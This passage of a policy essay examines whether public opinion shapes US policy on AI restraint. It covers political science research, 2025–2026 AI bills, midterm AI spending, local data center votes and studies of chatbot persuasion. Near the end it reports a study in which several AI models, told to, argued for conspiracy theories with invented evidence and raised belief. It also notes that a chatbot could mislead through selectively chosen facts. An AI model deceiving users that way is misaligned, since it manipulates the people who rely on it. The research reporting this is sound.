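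Next, they estimated what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups wanted. Average citizens were people in the middle of the income distribution, and affluent citizens were those at the 90th percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. For interest groups, they counted the powerful organizations on each side of a proposal, such as labor unions, the Chamber of Commerce and the industries that spend most on lobbying. They scored each proposal as ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number of groups in favor, O is the number opposed, and a lukewarm group counts as half. Because of the logarithms, the second group on a side changes the score more than the eleventh. A proposal with five strong opponents and no supporters scores −1.79.

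The wishes of all three predicted policy when taken separately. Gilens and Page then put them into a single regression, which estimates how much each matters while holding the others constant. Higher numbers in this table mean a stronger link with policy change.

| Whose preferences | Taken separately | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
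| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that when affluent citizens and interest groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. But a proposal supported by 80% of affluent citizens had a 45% chance of adoption, compared with 18% for one supported by 20% of them. They concluded that average citizens often get the policies they want, but only because affluent people want them too.

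This would be a serious problem for the public route. Even if an AI tool helped every middle-income voter understand the danger, policy would barely change unless affluent people or organized groups were also persuaded.

### What the critics found

Average and affluent citizens wanted nearly the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Gilens and Page attributed some of this correlation to survey error and used a corrected figure of 0.78. Even at 0.78, it is hard to tell which group politicians were following. In simulated data with that correlation, average citizens can have more than half the influence of affluent citizens and still appear to have almost none in over a fifth of trials.

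A simpler approach is to look at the cases where affluent and middle-income citizens disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. In the other 185 cases, affluent citizens got their way 98 times and middle-income citizens 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Affluent citizens had a clearer advantage in getting proposed changes adopted. Proposals that only they favored passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only middle-income citizens favored.

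The political scientist Peter Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income voters don't revolt because policy usually matches their preferences. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that affluent people were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this result came from 5.1% of the data. If middle-income people had been equally successful in those cases, only about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004. That is a small share, but the count treats all policies as equally important, and one decision about superintelligence could matter more than 19 others combined.

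*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) found a more basic problem with some of Gilens's work. To compare rich and poor, Gilens had kept only the proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This can create Simpson's paradox, a statistical illusion in which a trend within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. The invented numbers below show how this happens.

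| Proposal | Support among poor people | Support among affluent people | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which affluent people like more | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B, which affluent people like more | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C, which poor people like more | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| D, which poor people like more | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Proposal B has more support among poor people than proposal A and is more likely to pass, and the same is true of D compared with C. But if an analyst sorts all four by support among poor people, the average chance of passing is 35% at every level, so poor people's opinion seems not to matter. If the analyst sorts them by support among affluent people, the chance rises steadily from 25% to 45%. Poor people's opinion only seems irrelevant because the proposals that affluent people like more are also more likely to pass, for whatever reason.

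Enns tested this by creating artificial data in which rich and poor had equal influence, with a true value of 0.164 for each. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich. Enns then adjusted the real data for the higher success rate of proposals that affluent people liked more, and the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

That doesn't prove the two groups have equal influence. In further simulations where politicians listened to only one group, the adjusted method still gave similar estimates for both groups. Enns concluded that the data can't show which income group politicians follow. The data can still show whether policy follows the public as a whole, because the public and the interest groups often want different things. In that analysis, the estimate was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for membership groups such as unions.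 The gap between the public and business groups could be due to chance.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, asked Enns how much the correction changed the political conclusion, since rich people still seem to rule. Enns replied that if politicians had always ignored most voters, the public could do nothing, but the corrected results suggest that more political engagement could have more influence. If an adviser repeated the 2014 finding as settled fact, people who expect advanced AI to arrive whatever they do would have another reason not to take part in politics.

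Gelman and Enns agree that the data don't cover very rich people. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to count as affluent in this research. The research therefore doesn't directly measure how much influence a billionaire or the head of an AI company has. Enns thinks the very rich probably have too much influence.

### Large majorities that still lose

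Gilens and Page also found, without comparing income groups, that a policy change happened about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it and about 43% of the time when 80% did. Even proposals with strong support from both affluent people and interest groups passed only 56% of the time.

Policy can respond to public opinion and still go against the majority. Suppose a bill's chance of passing is always half its level of public support. Raising support from 40% to 80% then doubles the bill's chance of passing, from 20% to 40%, but it will still probably fail.

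American states show the same combination. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies in areas including abortion, policing, health care and education. State policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific policy, but it matched what the majority wanted only half the time, which is no better than chance for a policy that a state either has or lacks.

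Policy matched the majority more often on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures, where members have longer sessions and more staff. The match improved somewhat in later data on seven prominent health care and immigration policies, and states were more likely to move toward the majority's position when the majority was large.

Most of the public already supports AI safety standards but gives the issue low priority. Persuading more people to support the standards would probably help less than getting more of the current supporters to care how their representative votes on them.

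### How much pressure changes a legislator's vote

Surveys measure what people think of a general idea, but people may feel differently about an actual law. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) avoided this problem by comparing legislators' votes on a law with their own districts' later votes on the same law in a referendum. In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force such a vote on a law the legislature has just passed. Across 33 laws in 10 states, 66% of 4,192 legislators' votes matched the majority in their district. The figure for all laws is probably higher, because people tend to challenge laws that go against public opinion.

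Referendums also come after a campaign, when voters have heard arguments from both sides. According to Matsusaka, early polls on ballot measures poorly predict the final result. Support for AI safety standards might fall once companies advertised against a particular bill, so legislators have some reason not to treat today's polls as final.

When legislators' general ideology conflicted with what their district wanted, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. They were no more likely to side with the district if they held a competitive seat, if they could run for reelection or if the press was paying close attention. Other research that Matsusaka reviews found that legislators lose some support when they vote against their constituents, but usually too little to be a strong deterrent.

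Elections therefore seem to work mainly by choosing legislators who already agree with their voters. If the same is true of AI, replacing a senator who opposes restraint could do more than sending that senator thousands of letters. But most of the laws in Matsusaka's data had a clear liberal or conservative side, and AI doesn't yet divide the parties sharply. A legislator whose ideology gives no clear answer on AI may pay more attention to callers, at least until the parties take opposite positions.

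### Politicians who misjudge their voters

Some legislators may vote against the majority of their constituents because they misjudge what those constituents want. A state legislator votes on hundreds of bills and represents thousands of people, most of whom never get in touch. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared state politicians' estimates of their constituents' opinions with survey data. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans were further off.

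Politicians probably misjudge public opinion in part because they hear from an unrepresentative group. Broockman and Skovron found that Republican voters were especially likely to contact legislators. A politician who judges opinion by the messages they receive will make a similar mistake on any issue where one side writes more often.

Congressional staff, who advise politicians and read much of the mail, also misjudge opinion. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior staff about what people in their districts or states wanted. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted view of what their constituents wanted. The same could happen with AI policy in Brussels, where senior officials meet mostly with companies.

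*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, reports an experiment on whether correcting such mistakes changes how legislators vote. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special session of the legislature to consider spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the information they received is the best explanation for the difference.

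This suggests that telling leaders what the public thinks is itself useful advice. They only have to accept a survey result, not a theory about superintelligence. But the experiment covered one session in one state, and many legislators may not have had firm views on the issue.

A later attempt was much less successful. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited state legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on an online dashboard. Few did, and those who did were no better at estimating opinion afterward. Legislators may be more willing to use a short message about a bill they are about to vote on than a website of general survey data. They may also be less interested in correcting their views on issues where their party has a settled position.

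### What AI tools could repair

Misperception looks like the easiest of these problems for AI tools to reduce. Lax and Phillips estimated opinion in each state from national surveys, and software could do the same for every legislative district each time an AI bill came up. A good briefing would give more than one number, because support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative a poll offers.

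An honest briefing would also report that few constituents consider AI a priority, which might make a legislator feel safe ignoring the rest of the briefing. It would have to use real people's answers. A developer could save money by asking a language model to guess what voters in a district think, but the legislator would then be using the model's guess to correct their own.

AI tools could also make it easier for people to contact politicians, which would help if the people who now stay silent differ from those who write. A shift worker who doesn't know her representative's name could describe her worry in a minute and have it reach the right office before a vote. To keep staff from dismissing such messages as automated, a tool could confirm that each sender lives in the district and count each person once. The messages would then be closer to a survey, but they would still overrepresent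 people who had heard of the tool and chosen to use it, so they should supplement a random survey rather than replace it.

AI tools are less likely to offset the advantages of business groups. Gilens and Page found that the average business group had about as much influence as the average membership group. Business did better overall mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each issue. If AI made it easier to follow legislation and draft testimony, citizens could run more groups of their own, but companies can use the same tools and afford better ones. More membership groups wouldn't necessarily mean better representation either, because the positions of existing ones correlated at only 0.12 with the preferences of average citizens.

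Groups that want to stop a bill also have an easier task than groups that want to pass one. A federal bill must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, or refuse to end debate, and it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome this. Interest groups often oppose change. In Gilens and Page's data, at least one group took a position on 1,357 proposals. In 55% of these cases, most of the groups involved opposed the change, and in 36% most favored it.

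An AI adviser can't change the number of votes a bill needs. An automated negotiator might find an amendment that wins over the last few senators, but the amendment might remove the part that would have slowed AI development. A president can avoid some of these obstacles by issuing an order, though the next president can cancel it.

The same obstacles can favor restraint when a proposed change would weaken it. For example, 41 senators can normally block a bill that would override state AI laws, even if the other 59 support it. If Congress ever required companies to prove a powerful model safe before releasing it, opponents would need to get through the same process to repeal that law.

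## What became of public support for AI limits in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Congress twice considered preempting state AI laws in 2025. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. There were no comparable federal rules, so AI companies would have been left with very few rules.

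The freeze on state AI laws was part of a budget bill, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than the usual 60 votes. Yet on July 1, 99 of 100 senators voted to remove it. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, as had child safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a milder five-year version but abandoned it when the objections continued.

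Senators opposed the freeze less strongly than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had promoted the freeze, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. State officials and organized groups probably mattered more than the general public, since few voters were thinking about AI at the time. Those officials and groups also had the easier task of stopping a change. Public opinion may have helped by making the freeze awkward to defend.

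Republican leaders tried to revive preemption that autumn by attaching it to the annual defense bill, which does need 60 votes in the Senate. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left it out in December.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States on the list risked losing some of their broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

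The order went against the wishes of most Americans, who told pollsters they wanted more regulation. But it also called for officials to draft a federal law that would leave state child safety rules alone. Public opinion may have influenced that exception, since harm to children is one of the AI risks people worry about most.

### State laws that lost their strongest clause

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a safety report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic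 risk from their internal use of models, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes the two states' requirements as routine disclosure.

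Both laws had stronger predecessors. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which has no such ban. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. In both states, there was enough support to pass a law but not to keep the ban in it.

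SB 53 could still slow a company down indirectly, by attaching a penalty to its voluntary if-then commitments. Suppose a developer's published plan says it will delay any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has better safeguards. Because the law requires companies to follow their plans, California could fine the developer for releasing such a model without them. However, the company writes the plan and can revise it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, and a fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model.

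### Federal bills in 2026

In 2026, supporters of preempting state AI laws began to offer federal rules in exchange. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

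Obernolte and Trahan published the 269-page draft to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

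In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish model cards (short descriptions of what a model can do and how it was tested), assess and manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. These duties would vary with the developer's size. The sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

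Of these federal proposals, only a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. An audit can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the power to stop its release.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to a law. One reason was that Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

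After the November election, House Democrats had many ideas but no common plan. One party insider described the situation as "various tribes warring in the dark." Irwin and colleagues write that the progressive wing wants moratoriums and worker protections, while business-friendly members prefer milder measures, such as pacing advanced AI development instead of banning it. Others would start with disclosure rules or independent audits.

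| Measure | Main provisions | Would it slow development? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports | Only indirectly | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with faster incident reports | Only indirectly | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year, three-year freeze on state laws | Little, and it would block stronger state limits | Discussion draft |
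| FRONTIER Act | Model cards, risk management, audits, incident reports | Little | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Senate draft | Power to block unsafe models | Yes, if officials used the power | Draft, not passed |
| House Democrats' ideas | Range from disclosure rules to a ban on superintelligence | Depends on which idea wins | No agreed plan |

Policy had still moved somewhat since 2025. That year, the House was willing to freeze state AI laws for ten years with nothing in return. A year later, the main bipartisan proposal paired a three-year freeze with audits. Public opinion is one plausible reason for the change, but AI had also become more capable, and state laws had given companies a reason to want a single national rule.

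### AI money in the midterms

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which AI groups spent heavily on congressional races. They spent through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The main opposing network, Public First, wants binding safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network.

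News reports gave very different totals for the spending because they counted different groups:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $50 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, before election day |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, from federal filings up to November 6 |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from a separate tracker |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

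*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) gives the lowest figure. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the $72.3 million figure and divides it into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the $79 million figure, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

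The $250 million figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of it, leaving about $80 million for AI, which agrees with the tracker. The two trackers still differ by about $7 million, probably because they include different groups and payments. For one Senate candidate in South Carolina, for example, Gage found $3.2 million of industry support in federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports.

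Each of these totals leaves out some of the groups' spending. Leading the Future launched with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left, yet federal filings show only $27.9 million from the whole industry side. These filings list spending for or against federal candidates, so they exclude costs such as staff, polling and issue advertising.

The side that wanted more regulation therefore outspent the industry in these races by about $1.60 to $1. Much of that side's money came from an AI company, so the races did not simply pit citizens against companies. Leicht had warned that politicians would discount public concern if wealthy donors appeared to be behind it, and Public First gives them an excuse to do so.

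The largest contest was a June Democratic primary in New York City. The industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had cowritten the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future won mostly in safe seats and lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. An allied group backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

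Given the candidates' parties, these losses don't look like voters' judgment of the industry. The table shows the results for the 13 candidates Gage names for the two main networks.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (more regulation) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (less regulation) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

Every Democrat won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network supported them. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the industry's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Nothing in the list suggests that an AI network's support mattered more than a candidate's party, though the list isn't a random sample and at least one of the seats, in San Francisco, was safe for Democrats.

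Another reason not to read the results as a judgment on AI is that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject, as Curi found. A voter who saw a Leading the Future ad about something else and then voted against its candidate wasn't rejecting the case for light regulation.

Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, did make AI the subject of their attacks. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 candidates they targeted. That count includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups targeted him, so there were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, but a single defeat could have many causes.

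Even so, politicians may now fear AI money less. Much of a super PAC's influence comes from legislators' fear that it will spend against them, and Leading the Future now has a poor record. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the super PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

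### How much AI affected the vote

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as evidence that data centers were a top issue for most voters. But according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), voters could name several major factors, and more of them chose government corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. In pre-election polls that made voters pick one issue, 3% or fewer chose AI.

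The 56% also combines AI with data centers. It includes both people who fear superintelligence and people who dislike the noise of data center cooling fans, with no breakdown of how many are in each group.

In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue evidently didn't outweigh party loyalty for them.

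Newsweek had rated members of Congress on AI policy from skeptic to booster. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters, or 87%. That number means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If 85% of them were boosters too, being a booster made almost no difference.

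As counterevidence, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that Democrats used these ads mostly in districts that were harder to win.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. In almost half the key House races, the party's campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centers, especially attacks on Republicans for backing tax breaks for developers. Most of the messages were about money, though an ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

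Concern about AI was also part of issues that voters ranked higher. Voters' main worry about data centers is that they will raise electricity prices, so someone who told a pollster that the cost of living came first might have been partly angry about a data center. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than about living costs. Andrews won, although Democrats rarely win Senate seats in the state. She also benefited from an unpopular president and a national swing that gave Democrats a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

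AI was therefore probably a minor cause of the result. It can still matter to legislators, who must guess which issues will count in the next election. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about assembling small groups of voters who feel strongly, and gun control and abortion have swung elections without being most people's top issue.

### Votes against data centers

The clearest effect of opinion on policy was local. Communities in ten states voted on 41 data center measures, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two industry wins. About half the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and four other communities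 approved outright bans.

Many of the measures were binding as soon as they passed, so citizens didn't need to persuade legislators or outspend lobbyists, though some measures in Illinois were only advisory. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the result of 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in a typical town. Still, 71% of Ohioans in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new data centers, which suggests that opposition extended well beyond the places that voted.

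Voters rejected data centers mostly over costs and local effects rather than superintelligence. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. Trapnell also lists water, land and noise. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Texas organizer Matthew Rodriguez says rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

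State governments may now go further. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions on data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the state's new senator, wants to end its data center sales tax exemption, which could soon be worth $3.3 billion.

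### Whether a moratorium on data centers slows AI

A Piqua voter who backs a data center ban to protect the water supply hasn't chosen restraint in AI development. A ban in one town also mostly moves the data center to another, but enough bans could slow AI development even if nobody voted for them with that aim.

After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data center capacity that companies planned to add in the United States, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). For example, if the country had 100 units of capacity and companies planned to add 60 within a year, moratoria that stopped 45% of the addition would leave it with 133 units instead of 160, about 17% less.

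AI companies could absorb some of that loss by shifting computing power from customers to research or by building data centers abroad. Progress also depends on more than computing power. In a report that Irwin and colleagues summarize, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. A shortage of data centers would limit experiments, but it might only partly offset an acceleration of that size.

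A moratorium is also poorly targeted. It applies equally to a data center that stores family photographs and one that trains the world's most powerful model, and it doesn't require anyone to test that model. If companies used the delay to race with the computing power they already had, safety researchers would gain little from it.

Local opposition also might not last. A company that paid for its own power plant and lowered its neighbors' bills would address the main complaint, and some Democrats already prefer such agreements to bans. The AI Policy Institute's survey found much less support for a local ban when the alternative included safety rules and job protections.

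The votes could still help restrain AI development, because they showed politicians of both parties that opposing the AI industry is popular. A statewide moratorium would also give a governor something to bargain with. The state could, for instance, allow construction only for companies that submit their models to outside testing. None of the 2026 campaigns prominently proposed this, and an AI adviser that explained the difference between banning construction and setting conditions on models might help voters ask for it.

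### What the next Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers. The morning after the election, Hashim estimated that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Government approval would be a real restraint because a company couldn't release such a model without it.

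The president could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat might persuade Trump to sign, but concedes that Trump is unpredictable.

The outgoing Congress remains in office until early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to introduce it again in the new Congress. Some new members want much more than disclosure, including Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan who has called for a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California.

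If a strong law does pass, the influence of public opinion will have been mostly indirect. Voters who were angry about prices and corruption elected a party that was also more willing to regulate AI. This fits the research on elections, which suggests that voters influence policy more by replacing legislators than by persuading them.

### The European comparison

The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, a power that neither California nor New York gave its regulators.

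The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people had used a general-purpose model. Negotiators added most of the rules for such models after ChatGPT had made them famous. Public attention may have helped at that stage, but officials already had a bill to attach the rules to, and the rules didn't come from a mass movement about superintelligence. A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model in Europe, so the law slows development only if the Commission steps in or a company holds a model back to make sure it complies.

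## Whether AI tools inform people soundly

Labow reports that in late September 2026, only 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterms, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide who to vote for. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in Britain just after the 2024 general election and found that up to 13% had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

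Politics is also a small part of what people do with AI, and an AI tool can't inform voters about AI policy if they never ask it about the subject. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts politics at 3–4% of the conversations in two large collections, and people mostly wanted help with a practical task.

People who ask a chatbot seem to learn about as much as they would from a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in Britain research topics such as immigration and climate change, some with a chatbot and others with a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements slightly more and false ones slightly less, with average shifts of less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot users finished 6–10% sooner. These results are reassuring about accuracy, but people have had search engines since the 1990s, so a tool that informs them no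 better is unlikely to change how the public thinks about AI.

### Changing minds in both directions

Unlike a web page, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used this ability to challenge beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

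Belief in the theories fell by about 20%. In the first of the two main experiments, it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale. About 27% of the people who had argued with the AI ended up doubting their theory, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect hadn't significantly faded when the researchers contacted people again ten days and two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, an overlapping team, later reported similar success in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

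In these experiments, the researchers told the model to argue for the accurate side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

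Goldhaber's argument works only if people trust their advisers and that trust is well placed. But in this experiment, people also thought the misleading AI made stronger arguments, and their trust in AI grew more after talking with it.

The damage was reversible. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds, without significantly weakening its case against the theories. Developers could build in a rule like this, but most of the leading models in the last experiment behaved as if they had none. Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for the theories and allowed them to invent evidence:

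| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, but it persuaded people at least as much, so the models that made a larger share of false claims weren't more persuasive.

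Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o could mislead people somewhat by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A company that opposed a slowdown could have its chatbot do the same. The chatbot might accurately list every disease that AI could help cure but never mention a failed safety test, and someone who checked each sentence would find no errors.

The truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theories had much less effect on posting. The posts were hypothetical, but if the pattern holds for real ones, a preference cascade based on accurate claims might spread more easily than one based on false claims.

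### What persuasion costs in accuracy

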